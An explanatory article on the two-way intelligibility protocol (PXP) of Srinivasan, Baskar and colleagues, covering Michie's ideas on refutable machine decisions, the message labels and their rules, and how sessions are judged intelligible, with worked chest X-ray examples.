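# Two-way intelligibility protocols for communication between humans and machines

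## Why a one-way explanation may not be enough

A two-way intelligibility protocol is a set of rules for an exchange between a person and a machine-learning system about a single case, such as an X-ray or a molecule. Each side gives an answer and a reason, compares them with the other's, and marks its reply to show its current position. Ashwin Srinivasan, Michael Bain, Enrico Coiera and A. Baskar, who work on computing and health informatics in India and Australia, have developed the idea since 2022. They object that most work on "explainable" machine learning stops once the user has received a reason, so a user who finds a fault in the reason has no way to respond.

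*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) opens with a case in which a machine could not use a radiologist's objection to its explanation. The machine was a 2020 research system for detecting Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Neural networks estimated the probability of features that a radiologist would look for, and a decision tree (a branching series of tests on those probabilities) turned the estimates into a verdict. For one image, the system returned "not Covid" and gave the path through the tree as its reason: a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy patches where the lung should hold air), a high probability of an enlarged heart, and low probabilities of emphysema, collapsed lung and fibrosis. A senior radiologist objected that the reason did not mention an opacification in the right upper lobe, which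 was consistent with Covid. The exchange ended there. If the system had been able to use the objection, it might have raised its estimate for the right upper lobe and returned "Covid", with a reason that named the opacification, and the radiologist might then have agreed.

In the protocol, "not Covid" is a prediction and the list of probabilities is an explanation. Every reply contains both, plus a label that the papers call a "message-tag". RATIFY means the sender agrees with the other side's prediction and explanation, and REJECT means it disagrees with both. REFUTE means the sender objects and keeps its own view, while REVISE means it has changed its view. A fixed comparison of the two predictions and the two explanations determines the label. Baskar and colleagues treat the radiologist's reply, which calls the explanation incomplete, as a REFUTE. The imagined correction would be a REVISE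 and the final agreement a RATIFY. Two more labels, INIT and TERM, open and close the exchange, which is called a session.

"Intelligible" here describes a relation between a sender, a message and a particular receiver, so no explanation is intelligible in general. For example, when a second radiologist assessed the X-ray system's explanations, they objected to different ones than the first had. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) mentions this but doesn't give the figures.

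### Thompson's table and the human window

The worry is much older than the Covid system. Srinivasan and Bain credit much of their thinking to Donald Michie (1923–2007), a British pioneer of artificial intelligence and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. Michie's best illustration of the problem came from chess, and Srinivasan and colleagues quote it at length from *The Creative Computer* (1984), which he wrote with R. Johnston.

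At a computing congress in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing this ending, so he had the machine work out what to do in every possible position and stored the moves in an enormous look-up table. He invited International Masters to play the queen's side and demonstrate the win against the table, but they could not do it, even after many attempts. The program kept making defensive moves that looked bizarre to them, such as separating the king from the rook. The masters wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but neither the program nor Thompson could supply one, and the answer each time was "It's in the table."

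The table played correctly, but it held only a move for each position, with no plan or principle connecting the moves, so there was nothing to pass on. Michie did not think this always mattered. He allowed that science might even gain from accurate but opaque machines, since an unexpected prediction would force scientists to look for a new explanation. He worried about automated factories, air traffic control and nuclear power. He imagined two supervisors, responsible for stepping in if a control system malfunctions, watching it do the equivalent of separating its king and rook. They have to decide whether this is a fault or a better move than they would have found, and they can get no information from the system that would settle it. Michie concluded that a responsibly designed system must make decisions that are "not only scrutable but refutable". Being refutable requires not only an explanation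 but also a way for somebody to show that the explanation is wrong.

Michie had by then named the limit that the masters ran into. In a 1982 article he described a "human window" of comprehension, whose size depends on how much the brain can store and how fast it can compute. Muggleton and Michie (1996) later gave rough numbers in *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*. A person takes in about 30 bits of information per second through any one channel, holds about seven items in short-term memory, and needs about two seconds to recall a familiar "chunk" from long-term memory, with errors of around 30 per cent either way. By those figures, a rule with four conditions fits comfortably in the window, but a rule with forty does not, however correct it is, let alone a table of every position in an endgame. Danny Kopec's work of the same year, which Baskar and colleagues cite, examined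 chess advice that fell outside the window, as well as real accidents, including the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island.

### Three grades of machine learning

In 1988 Michie developed the human window into a classification of learning systems. A *weak* system only has to get better at its task as it sees more data. It may perform superbly, and by this criterion Thompson's table is no worse for being unexplained. A *strong* system must also communicate what it has learned in a form that people can understand, which Michie assumed would be symbolic, such as rules or logical statements. An *ultra-strong* system must also teach, so that the person who receives its explanation then performs better. For X-rays, a weak system would classify the images, a strong one would also print its rules, and an ultra-strong one would also make the radiologist better at reading X-rays.

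The step from strong to ultra-strong is the important one because it moves the test from the explanation's form to its effect on a person. An explanation can have the right form and still make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) had people learn simple two-person games, some with the help of a symbolic theory that a machine had learned. Those given a theory did significantly better than people who taught themselves when the theory fitted what the researchers call a "cognitive window", and significantly worse when it did not. Both kinds of theory were symbolic, so both could arguably have met Michie's strong criterion.

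People can read a fluent explanation and still not learn what it was meant to teach. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing the examples that would be most informative to see next. One group learned alone, another received explanations from a pipeline built on language models, and a third received concise explanations by experts. The machine-generated explanations were not enough to teach the strategy, and the usual measures of a language model's quality were a poor guide to what people learned. This result covers only one strategy and the models of 2025.

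### What Michie left out

All three grades describe only what the machine tells the person, not what the person tells the machine. Baskar and colleagues point out that symmetry would suggest a "machine window" as well, a limit on the messages that a given machine can take in and use, and that Michie's 1988 scheme has none. The scheme also has no way to measure how intelligible a message is, a gap that Ai and colleagues later addressed. Michie seems to have left out the machine's side partly on purpose. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, and Michie described his own approach as in some sense the reverse of this.

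Michie did consider the other direction. In 1996, Muggleton and Michie complained that ordinary software repeats its errors indefinitely because it cannot learn from corrections, and they imagined an electronic diary that works out a rule for recurring meetings from a few examples and asks its owner to approve it. They also defined when a "two-way interaction" is intelligible. Their definition requires the concepts the machine uses in the interaction to stay logically equivalent to some of the user's own as both sets of concepts grow. This covers intelligibility to the user, but not whether the user's messages mean anything to the machine.

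### The case for repeated exchange

In 2022, Srinivasan and colleagues argued that designers of decision-support systems, where a machine advises and a person decides, should aim for "repeated, two-way intelligibility" instead of a one-way explanation of each recommendation. They did not extend the argument to autonomous agents or plain statistical analysis.

One reason a one-way explanation may not be enough is that the person may know something the machine doesn't. In an example borrowed from a 1992 paper, a chart shows scattered points marked plus or minus, and the task is to predict the sign of a new point. With only the points to go on, this is little better than guesswork. Then a geographer reveals that the chart is a map of the world and supplies the coastlines. The plus points turn out to be port cities, and accuracy rises to 100 per cent. No explanation from the machine, however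 clear, could have produced that gain, because the geographer had the missing information.

With enough data and computing power, a neural network might reconstruct the coastlines unaided. The paper raises this objection and replies that there may not be enough of either. It adds that a decision-maker who does not know whether the machine lacks a fact does best to supply it anyway, since the machine can ignore redundant information. This works if supplying the fact takes little effort. The paper assumes for now that messages between person and machine use no time or other resources, which a busy clinician might dispute.

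A one-way explanation also gives the system no way to act on an objection. "One-shot explainability" has been compared to a car that reports its speed as 212,085 furlongs per fortnight (about 127 kilometres per hour) and then does nothing when the driver brakes. Better explanations would fix the useless unit but not the brakes. An expert will soon lose patience with a system that makes the same kind of mistake on the same kind of data after the expert has pointed it out. The Covid system would have repeated its mistakes in this way, because its makers built its model once and left it unchanged. Hard problems may also need repeated exchanges, since neither side may have the complete answer at the start and a single correction may only expose the next disagreement.

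To make it testable, the proposal lists actions from which an observer may infer that a message was intelligible, such as a person refuting a machine's explanation. It treats intelligible messages as necessary but not sufficient for collaboration. People also fail to override a machine's errors, a tendency known as automation bias, so a scheme that relies on human objections inherits human weaknesses. The expectation in 2022 was that, for some years, an expert who wanted to instruct such a system would need a working knowledge of machine learning, or help from someone who had it, because machines handled ordinary language too poorly. That obstacle shrank quickly once large language models became good at conversation.

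They also conceded that some tools may need no explanations. Their example is ARDA, Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. More than 100 clinicians labelled its training data, a clinical trial tested it, and it helps with triage in places where one clinician may see thousands of patients a day, which leaves no time for a dialogue about each retina. The concession appears in a footnote, but other researchers have made it a general policy. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unfit for clinical use, and that medicine should treat machine-learning systems like drugs whose mechanism nobody knows but whose benefits a randomised trial can establish. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that this may let clinicians use such systems, and object only that it falls short of what a human colleague can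 offer. A trial establishes how often a tool is right across patients like those in the trial, but it gives little help to the radiologist who can see a patch in the right upper lobe that the machine's explanation omits. The argument for two-way exchange is therefore strongest where a person remains responsible for each decision and may have information about the case that the machine lacks.

### Neighbouring ideas and the sequence of papers

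Others had already described explanation as a kind of conversation. Drawing on the social sciences, Tim Miller argued in 2019 that an explanation has to suit the person who receives it. In work from 2018 and 2021, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach proposed that explanation should run in both directions, with recipients able to question and rebut what they are told. Baskar and colleagues add to these accounts a small formal vocabulary of labels, from which an observer can judge a session without interpreting every sentence in it. They also treat the two sides alike, so the machine may refute the person and the person may revise. In older work on argument-based machine learning, experts attach reasons to their examples, but the machine never challenges those reasons.

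*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a related protocol in which a person has a limited number of rounds to question a language model about a statement before accepting or rejecting it. If the rounds run out first, the statement is rejected. The statement stays fixed throughout, and any revision starts a new review. In the protocol of Baskar and colleagues, by contrast, revision during a session is one of the main things to look for.

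The work came out in stages. The position paper of May 2022 made the case in prose and sketched the messages the two sides might exchange. The formal model followed in 2023, with proofs but no working implementation, and named the protocol PXP, short for "predict and explain". The journal *Machine Learning* published the final version under the same title (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025). In October 2024, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) reported the first implementation in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, with a language model on the machine's side and X-ray diagnosis and drug synthesis as the tasks. They presented the work in 2025. Shraddha Surana, Srinivasan and Bain applied the idea to programming, with a 2025 paper on a set of program-synthesis puzzles and a 2026 paper on building systems for data analysis.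 The latest result of this programming work is a free desktop application, which Surana and Srinivasan (2026) describe in *Dhaani*. A language model proposes each module of a program with an explanation, the user assesses it, and the application records every round as ratify, revise, refute or reject.

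## How the four labels are chosen

In the formal model behind these applications, choosing a label can take two comparisons. If the predictions and explanations both agree, or both differ, the first comparison determines the label. If only the predictions or only the explanations agree, the agent that received the message tries to learn from it and then compares again.

### What a PEX agent consists of

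Baskar and colleagues use the term PEX agent for any person or machine that can predict, explain, learn and compare. Each agent has a model, which the paper calls a hypothesis, and a store of data. Each entry in the store has four parts: a case, a prediction about it, an explanation of that prediction, and the source of the prediction and explanation. The model can take any form. The Covid system's model was its networks and decision tree, while a radiologist's is whatever training and habits they use to read a film.

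Five functions work on the model and the store:

- PREDICT returns the agent's prediction for a case, using its current model.
- EXPLAIN returns the agent's reason for that prediction.
- LEARN takes the current model and the store of data and returns a model, which may be new or may be the old one unchanged.
- MATCH takes two predictions and returns true or false.
- AGREE takes two explanations and returns true or false.

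Each agent supplies its own functions, and the protocol doesn't specify how they work. In the Covid system, PREDICT meant running the networks and following the tree, while for a radiologist it means looking at the film. The two agents may even have different versions of MATCH and AGREE, so one may find a match where the other doesn't. Baskar and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside by assuming "compatible" agents, whose comparisons give the same results as each other's throughout a session.

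LEARN has the most freedom because it doesn't have to act on every message. An earlier draft of the model, *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Learn and Explain* (2023), points out that a learner might collect a reasonable number of examples before building a new model. To an observer, this would look like a series of refusals followed by a sudden change of mind.

### Messages and sessions

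A message names the other agent and contains a label, a case, a prediction and an explanation. Without the name, it has the form (label, (x, y, e)), where x is the case, y the prediction and e the explanation. Even a RATIFY message restates the sender's own prediction and explanation, so an agent cannot just reply "yes". Two symbols can stand in for missing content. A question mark means "not known", and an agent may use it only in the message that opens a session. A black triangle replaces the explanation in answers from an oracle, which is a source that is always right, as a laboratory test ideally is.

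A session covers one case, although Baskar and colleagues note that a message could just as well carry a list of cases. After the INIT, the two agents take turns. Either can answer any message with TERM, and neither can start another session until it has closed the current one. They compare this to a plain old telephone line. If an agent does not close the session, it deals with an incoming message in five steps:

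1. It adds the message to its store, with a record of who sent it.
2. It uses its current model to produce its own prediction and explanation for the case.
3. It applies MATCH to the two predictions and AGREE to the two explanations.
4. If exactly one of these comes out true, it runs LEARN, produces a fresh prediction and explanation, and compares those with the message.
5. It sends the resulting label, together with the prediction and explanation that its model now gives.

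An agent may open with a question mark in place of its prediction, its explanation or both, which amounts to asking for them. MATCH and AGREE return false whenever one of the items is a question mark, so an opening that lacks both would get a REJECT under the ordinary rule. Baskar and colleagues instead have the other agent answer any opening that contains a question mark with a REFUTE that gives its own prediction and explanation. A count of the REFUTEs in a record of sessions will therefore include some answers to questions as well as objections.

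### From two comparisons to a label

The outcomes of MATCH and AGREE give four cases:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations do not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| Predictions do not match | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

In the formal model, these cases are four conditions called guards. Suppose agent n receives a message from agent m with prediction yₘ and explanation eₘ. Agent n's own model gives the prediction yₙ and the explanation eₙ. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

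| Guard | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| g₁ | MATCH(yₙ, yₘ) ∧ AGREE(eₙ, eₘ) | The predictions match and the explanations agree |
| g₂ | MATCH(yₙ, yₘ) ∧ ¬AGREE(eₙ, eₘ) | The predictions match but the explanations do not agree |
| g₃ | ¬MATCH(yₙ, yₘ) ∧ AGREE(eₙ, eₘ) | The predictions do not match but the explanations agree |
| g₄ | ¬MATCH(yₙ, yₘ) ∧ ¬AGREE(eₙ, eₘ) | Neither the predictions nor the explanations agree |

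Each comparison is either true or false, so exactly one guard holds for any complete message. Under g₁ the agent sends RATIFY, and under g₄ it sends REJECT. Under g₂ or g₃ it runs LEARN, which gives it a new prediction y′ₙ and a new explanation e′ₙ (either of which may be the same as before). It then applies one more test:

g′: MATCH(y′ₙ, yₘ) ∧ AGREE(e′ₙ, eₘ)

In words, the agent's new prediction and explanation must match and agree with those in the message, respectively. If g′ is true, the agent sends REVISE; otherwise, it sends REFUTE. Later experiments with language models define REVISE differently, and later programming systems limit which labels each side can use.

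Under this rule, an agent sends REVISE only if it ends up agreeing with the other side on everything. If its update brings only partial agreement, it sends REFUTE. By then it has already run LEARN, and its reply contains the updated model's output, so an agent can send REFUTE just after updating its model. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 protocols for communication between AI agents, including PXP. It interprets a REFUTE as meaning that an agent understood the other's reasoning, found it wrong or insufficient, and will not update its model. That may be true of many REFUTEs, but the formal rule doesn't guarantee it. The agent may have updated its model, and MATCH and AGREE only compare outputs, so they cannot establish that either agent understood the other.

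The test g′ is also limited to the case under discussion. A machine that stored this X-ray as a special exception, and changed nothing else, could pass the test and send REVISE. Whether the correction carries over to similar X-rays depends entirely on how LEARN works.

Explanatory interactive learning, a neighbouring method, uses a similar set of cases. A person checks a machine's reasons as well as its answers, and judges each answer to be right for the right reasons, right for the wrong reasons, or wrong for the wrong reasons. Only an answer that is right for the wrong reasons leads to a correction of the model. *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Learn and Explain* notes that this work does not seem to deal with answers that are wrong for the right reasons, which PXP covers under g₃. A PXP agent, however, has no access to the correct answers or reasons. It can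 only check whether the other agent's answer and reason are like its own, and the machine checks the person in the same way.

Both schemes leave the model unchanged when the answer and the reason are both wrong. This seems backwards, since a completely mistaken agent has the most to learn. One possible justification is that the two sides then have nothing in common from which to work out what needs changing. In PXP, the agent still stores the message. In Baskar and colleagues' version, an agent that receives TERM runs LEARN once more on everything it has stored, so a rejected message can still affect the model after the session closes. In the earlier draft, an agent learned from a TERM only if it came from an oracle.

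### One X-ray in every cell

Suppose that a machine and a radiologist are looking at film 7, an invented chest X-ray. For both of them, predictions match if they name the same diagnosis, and explanations agree if they name the same kind of finding in the same place. The relevant part of the machine's model is the rule "white patch in right lower lobe → pneumonia". A radiologist's knowledge doesn't come as a list of rules, but it helps to write it that way here. The machine opens the session with this message:

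(INIT, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in right lower lobe))

The radiologist's reply depends on the model they start from and, under g₂ and g₃, on whether a second look at the film persuades them:

| Tests | Radiologist's model before | Radiologist's model after | Radiologist's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | White patch in right lower lobe → pneumonia | Unchanged | (RATIFY, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in right lower lobe)) |
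| g₂, then g′ true | White patch behind heart → pneumonia | White patch in right lower lobe → pneumonia | (REVISE, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in right lower lobe)) |
| g₂, then g′ false | White patch behind heart → pneumonia | Unchanged | (REFUTE, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch behind heart)) |
| g₃, then g′ true | White patch in right lower lobe → tumour | White patch in right lower lobe → pneumonia | (REVISE, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in right lower lobe)) |
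| g₃, then g′ false | White patch in right lower lobe → tumour | Unchanged | (REFUTE, (film 7, tumour, white patch in right lower lobe)) |
| g₄ | Enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs → heart failure | Unchanged | (REJECT, (film 7, heart failure, enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs)) |

Sending INIT does not alter the machine's model, so it still has its original rule when the reply arrives. It then runs through the same five steps. If its LEARN function can accommodate the radiologist's objections, the machine's side looks like this:

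| Reply from the radiologist | Machine's model after | Machine's next message |
|---|---|---|
| RATIFY or REVISE | Unchanged | (TERM, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in right lower lobe)) |
| REFUTE, with the patch behind the heart | White patch behind heart → pneumonia | (REVISE, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch behind heart)) |
| REFUTE, with the tumour | White patch in right lower lobe → tumour | (REVISE, (film 7, tumour, white patch in right lower lobe)) |
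| REJECT | Unchanged | (TERM, (film 7, pneumonia, white patch in right lower lobe)) |

The machine could also answer RATIFY or REVISE with RATIFY, and REJECT with REJECT, before someone closes the session. If LEARN could not accommodate an objection, the machine would send REFUTE with its original prediction and explanation. The radiologist might then reply with REFUTE, and the basic rule would let this exchange continue indefinitely. A modified version of the protocol limits the number of repeats.

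A longer session shows how a REFUTE can hide a change of mind. It follows the sequence of labels and guards in a worked example from *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Learn and Explain*, with film 7 filled in. The machine sends the same INIT as before, and the radiologist starts with "white patch behind heart → pneumonia". The diagnoses match and the findings differ, so g₂ holds and the radiologist looks again. They now notice the patch in the right lower lobe and decide that the shadow behind the heart was nothing. But the patch is round, which to this radiologist suggests a tumour. Their model has become "round white patch in right lower lobe → tumour". The new explanation agrees with the machine's, but the new diagnosis no longer matches, so g′ is false and they send:

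(REFUTE, (film 7, tumour, round white patch in right lower lobe))

The radiologist has given up both their original diagnosis and their original reason, and partly because of what the machine sent, yet the label is the same as if they had not moved at all. The machine now finds that the explanations agree and the diagnoses don't, so g₃ holds. It runs LEARN and splits its rule in two. A round white patch in the right lower lobe now means tumour, and any other white patch there still means pneumonia. With this model it agrees with the radiologist on both counts, g′ is true, and it sends:

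(REVISE, (film 7, tumour, round white patch in right lower lobe))

The radiologist's model gives the same diagnosis and the same finding, so g₁ holds. They reply with:

(RATIFY, (film 7, tumour, round white patch in right lower lobe))

The machine closes with a TERM that contains the same diagnosis and finding. Neither model changes in these last two steps, unless the radiologist's final run of LEARN turns up something new.

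The outcome depended on AGREE accepting loose matches. "White patch" and "round white patch" counted as the same finding because they named the same kind of thing in the same place. If both sides had required identical wording, the machine would have found that neither the diagnoses nor the explanations agreed. It would have replied with REJECT and kept its old rule without running LEARN.

### What counts as a match

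The protocol leaves the definition of MATCH mostly open. Baskar and colleagues require it to return the same result whichever prediction comes first. For a diagnosis, checking whether the two predictions are equal is often enough, provided both sides use the same list of diagnoses.

Comparing numbers usually requires a tolerance, and matching within a tolerance is not transitive, so two numbers can both match a third without matching each other. Suppose that agents estimate what share of a lung is cloudy, and that two estimates match if they are within 5 percentage points of each other. An estimate of 20 per cent matches 24, and 24 matches 28, but 20 does not match 28. An agent that estimates 24 per cent could therefore ratify both of the others.

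AGREE can also have an exact definition when explanations are logical rules. Baskar and colleagues give an example from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that builds such rules from examples and background knowledge. EXPLAIN returns the rule the agent used to make its prediction, and LEARN builds new rules using the field's usual techniques. Two explanations agree if their rules are equivalent under a test that Gordon Plotkin described in 1971. One rule subsumes another if, after suitable substitutions for its variables, every part of it appears in the other, and two rules are equivalent if each subsumes the other. Renaming a variable or reordering or repeating conditions makes no difference, but adding a new condition, such as that the patch is round, generally does. The test also needs a shared vocabulary, and *A Protocol for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents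 That Learn and Explain* assumes that the agents have already exchanged definitions of their terms.

Even this clean definition can have an unwelcome effect on the labels, because the rule that EXPLAIN returns contains its conclusion as well as its conditions. If the conclusion is a diagnosis, "white patch in right lower lobe → pneumonia" and "white patch in right lower lobe → tumour" are not equivalent, although their conditions are the same. Explanations can then never agree when the diagnoses differ, so g₃ never holds. Every difference of diagnosis leads to a REJECT, and neither side runs LEARN in response. Comparing only the conditions of the two rules would avoid this. Baskar and colleagues call their definitions illustrative, but the example suggests that designers should check which cells their choice of AGREE leaves empty.

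Explanations in ordinary language are much harder to compare. "Consolidation at the right base" and "white patch in right lower lobe" may describe the same shadow but share hardly any words, while adding "no" to the second reverses its meaning. Comparing words is therefore not enough, and there is no agreed procedure for comparing meanings. Baskar and colleagues expect that deciding whether two explanations agree may require a separate model built from data. That model will make mistakes, and because the label depends directly on AGREE, a wrong result can turn a REFUTE into a RATIFY. The alternative is a person's judgement, which the human side relies on anyway, but a person may apply a stricter standard late in the day than in the morning.

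Prose explanations can also agree partially, but AGREE has to return true or false. The radiologist complained that the Covid system's explanation left something out. Suppose the radiologist's own diagnosis was "Covid", so the predictions did not match. If AGREE treats the omission as a disagreement, the guards give REJECT. If AGREE ignores the omission, g₃ holds and the radiologist can send REFUTE, which is the label that Baskar and colleagues give this reply. But ignoring omissions would also produce a RATIFY whenever the machine's diagnosis was right and its explanation was incomplete, so the radiologist would have no way to report what was missing.

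They mention extending the comparisons to a logic with more than two values as a possible improvement. An agent could then be unsure whether it agrees, and would have reason to ask further questions before choosing a label. PXP currently has no message for such questions, since its only questions are the ones that open a session.

### The oracle

An agent can also ask the oracle, which the papers write as Δ, about a case. The oracle is not a PEX agent. It never opens a session, and the only label it sends is TERM. To ask about film 7, the radiologist sends (INIT, (film 7, ?, ?)), and the oracle might reply with (TERM, (film 7, tumour, ▲)). The triangle means that there is no reason beyond the oracle's authority, so the answer is guaranteed but not explained.

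Under the guarantee, once an oracle's answer about a case is in an agent's store, every model that LEARN produces must give a prediction that matches it, which limits the labels the agent can send. Suppose the radiologist knows from a biopsy, which acts as the oracle, that film 7 shows a tumour, and the machine then proposes pneumonia. If the two sides at least agree on the finding, the radiologist runs LEARN, but no permitted result can match "pneumonia", so the radiologist has to send REFUTE, however good the machine's argument is.

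Baskar and colleagues argue that agents have reason to talk to each other even when an oracle can give perfect answers, because consulting it may take much more time or money than a conversation. This is likely when the oracle stands for a real-world experiment. For example, it would be impractical to perform a biopsy for every shadow on an X-ray. They add a second condition, that at least one of the agents can make effective use of the other's predictions and explanations. The oracle also never gives reasons, so an agent that wants an explanation has to get it from another agent or work it out alone.

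Two agents can also divide the oracle queries between them. With 100 films, each could ask the oracle about a different 50 and discuss the rest with the other agent, who has those answers. If a session ends in agreement and MATCH is transitive, both agents' predictions match the oracle's, even though only one of them asked. This can fail when MATCH allows a numerical tolerance, because such a match isn't transitive. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the oracle's answer for the cloudy share of a lung is 20 per cent. An agent that has this answer may keep predicting 24, and a second agent predicting 28 may ratify that prediction despite being 8 points from the oracle's answer.

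Real oracles can also violate the assumption. A biopsy needle can miss a tumour, and the protocol has no way to mark an oracle's answer as doubtful or to withdraw it. An agent that had stored a false negative would have to refuse every later correct diagnosis of that film.

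## When an exchange counts as intelligible

Baskar and colleagues use the record of labels that each side sent during a session to judge whether the two sides understood each other. In their model, intelligibility emerges as the protocol runs, so an observer can assess a session without inspecting the machine's internals or questioning the radiologist. This is convenient if the labels are good evidence of understanding.

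### The six axioms

The argument that a receiver's responses are good evidence of intelligibility starts from six conditional statements, which the papers call intelligibility axioms. In each one, an observer sees what the receiver does with an explanation and infers that the receiver found it intelligible.

| | The machine receives a human's explanation | The human receives a machine's explanation |
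|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | If the machine ratifies the explanation, it is intelligible to the machine | If the human ratifies the explanation, it is intelligible to the human |
| Refutability | If the machine refutes the explanation, it is intelligible to the machine | If the human refutes the explanation, it is intelligible to the human |
| Performance | If the machine uses the explanation to improve its performance, it is intelligible to the machine | If the human uses the explanation to improve their performance, it is intelligible to the human |

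Srinivasan and colleagues started in 2022 with two axioms, machine performance and human refutability. They broadened the first to cover any expert knowledge a person supplies, such as the geographer's coastlines, and took the second from Michie's demand for decisions that people can refute. Neither covered a person who learns something from a machine or a machine that objects to a person's reason, so the same paper added human performance and machine refutability. The confirmation axioms came with the formal model in 2023.

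Experiments in drug design illustrate the machine-performance axiom. Researchers gave two kinds of neural network about 100 definitions that chemists use to describe molecules, such as functional groups and ring structures, and compared the networks' predictions with and without them on 73 datasets. The definitions improved the first network's predictions on 71 datasets and worsened them on two. They improved the predictions of the second network, which treats a molecule as a graph of connected atoms, on 63 datasets, made no difference on nine and worsened them on one. Under the axiom, the definitions were intelligible to each network on the datasets where its predictions improved. The axiom does not establish whether they were intelligible on the others, since a network that gained nothing may already have had the same information in another form.

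The effect of a message depends on the receiver as well as the content. In a 1995 toxicology study, two symbolic learning systems received the same chemical knowledge in the same format, in four cumulative sets. The second set made one system more accurate and the other less accurate. The third improved only the system that the second had made less accurate.

Srinivasan and colleagues used the Covid system to illustrate human refutability. A senior radiologist assessed its explanations for 30 X-rays and found 17 sufficient, five incomplete and eight incorrect. Incomplete and incorrect verdicts count as refutations, so the axiom implies that those 13 explanations were intelligible to the radiologist. It implies nothing about the 17 sufficient ones, which is a strange result for a test of explanations. The confirmation axiom covers those 17 as well, if calling an explanation sufficient amounts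 to ratifying it, but then all 30 explanations pass. With both axioms, any clear verdict on an explanation, for or against, is evidence that the person understood it.

### Why the axioms are not circular

The axioms seem to assume what they are supposed to establish. A machine cannot use knowledge that means nothing to it, and a person cannot refute an explanation they do not understand, so the explanation must have been intelligible before the receiver acted on it. Srinivasan and colleagues raise this objection and reply that, because intelligibility is necessary for the action, the action is sufficient to infer intelligibility.

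The axioms give sufficient but not necessary conditions for intelligibility. If a hospital visitor asks for directions to the X-ray department and then walks straight there, an onlooker can infer that the directions were intelligible. But if the visitor stays in the lobby, the onlooker can't infer that they were unintelligible, because the visitor may have understood them and chosen to wait. Similarly, a radiologist who doesn't respond to an explanation may still have understood all of it.

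This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves open whether the actions require understanding. The visitor might have ignored the directions and followed the signs. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with human performance, because a radiologist who improves after reading a machine's explanations may have improved for some other reason. They cite experiments by Ai and colleagues that were designed to isolate the effect of explanations.

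The difficulty is worse for refutation. The 2022 paper requires only that the person class the explanation as incomplete or incorrect, which they could do even if it were written in a language they can't read. The paper also sketches a stricter kind of refutation that includes a counter-example. If a machine's rule is "white patch in right lower lobe → pneumonia", the radiologist could show that the rule is too general with a film in which such a patch is a tumour, or too specific with a film of pneumonia without the patch. Finding either film on purpose requires some grasp of what the rule covers, and an observer can check the film without deciding whether the radiologist understood the rule. However, PXP does not require a counter-example. A REFUTE contains only the sender's own prediction and explanation for the case under discussion.

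### From labels to a verdict

The formal definitions use only the labels. A session is *one-way intelligible* for an agent if it meets two conditions:

1. The agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE.
2. The agent sends no REJECT.

A session is one-way intelligible for the radiologist if the radiologist apparently understood the machine, judging by the labels the radiologist sent. A session is *two-way intelligible* if it is one-way intelligible for both agents.

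The longer session about film 7, in which the radiologist moved from pneumonia to a tumour, is two-way intelligible because the radiologist sent a RATIFY, the machine sent a REVISE, and neither sent a REJECT.

Whether a session counts as one-way or two-way intelligible can depend on how an agent closes it. Suppose the radiologist had ratified the machine's opening message. If the machine had replied with TERM, it would have sent only INIT and TERM, and the session would have been intelligible for the radiologist alone. If it had replied with RATIFY and left the closing to the radiologist, the session would have been two-way intelligible, even though neither would have understood any more or less. Anyone who compares two systems by counting two-way sessions should therefore check that both close sessions the same way.

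Between compatible agents, the second condition adds nothing, because a session that contains a RATIFY or REVISE cannot also contain a REJECT. It matters only when the agents' comparisons conflict or when an implementation relaxes the rules. The first condition has a larger effect because, under the formal rule, an agent sends RATIFY or REVISE only when its prediction and explanation both fit the other agent's. A session between compatible agents can therefore be intelligible for either of them only if they come to agree on both.

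Srinivasan, Bania and colleagues (2024) adapt Michie's terms to define two further grades for a single session. Their paper, *Implementation and Application of an Intelligibility Protocol for Interaction with an LLM*, is another version of the one that reported the first implementation. A session is *strongly intelligible* for an agent if every label the agent sends, apart from INIT and TERM, is RATIFY or REVISE. It is *ultra-strongly intelligible* if, in addition, at least one of those labels is REVISE. The longer session about film 7 is ultra-strongly intelligible for the machine. It isn't even strongly intelligible for the radiologist, because they sent a REFUTE, although they had changed both their diagnosis and their reason before sending it.

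In the 2023 model, Baskar and colleagues instead apply the two terms to all of the sessions with a system. Roughly, a system is strongly intelligible to a person if every session is one-way intelligible for that person, and ultra-strongly intelligible if the person also revises their view along the way. The 2024 version applies the terms to one conversation about one case, so the two versions can easily give different results. A machine could have a strong session with a radiologist about film 7, but the system would not be strongly intelligible to the radiologist if they rejected its message about film 8.

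The choice also affects which sessions can earn the top grade. Between compatible agents, a REVISE means the two sides now agree on everything, so only RATIFY or TERM can follow it. A single session therefore cannot contain a REVISE from each side or be ultra-strong for both. Over many sessions, the radiologist can revise on some films and the machine on others, which is closer to what people usually mean by learning from each other. In 2024, Srinivasan and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of a strong session in which the human revises, the machine revises, and both then ratify. That sequence is possible only under the looser definition of REVISE used in their experiments.

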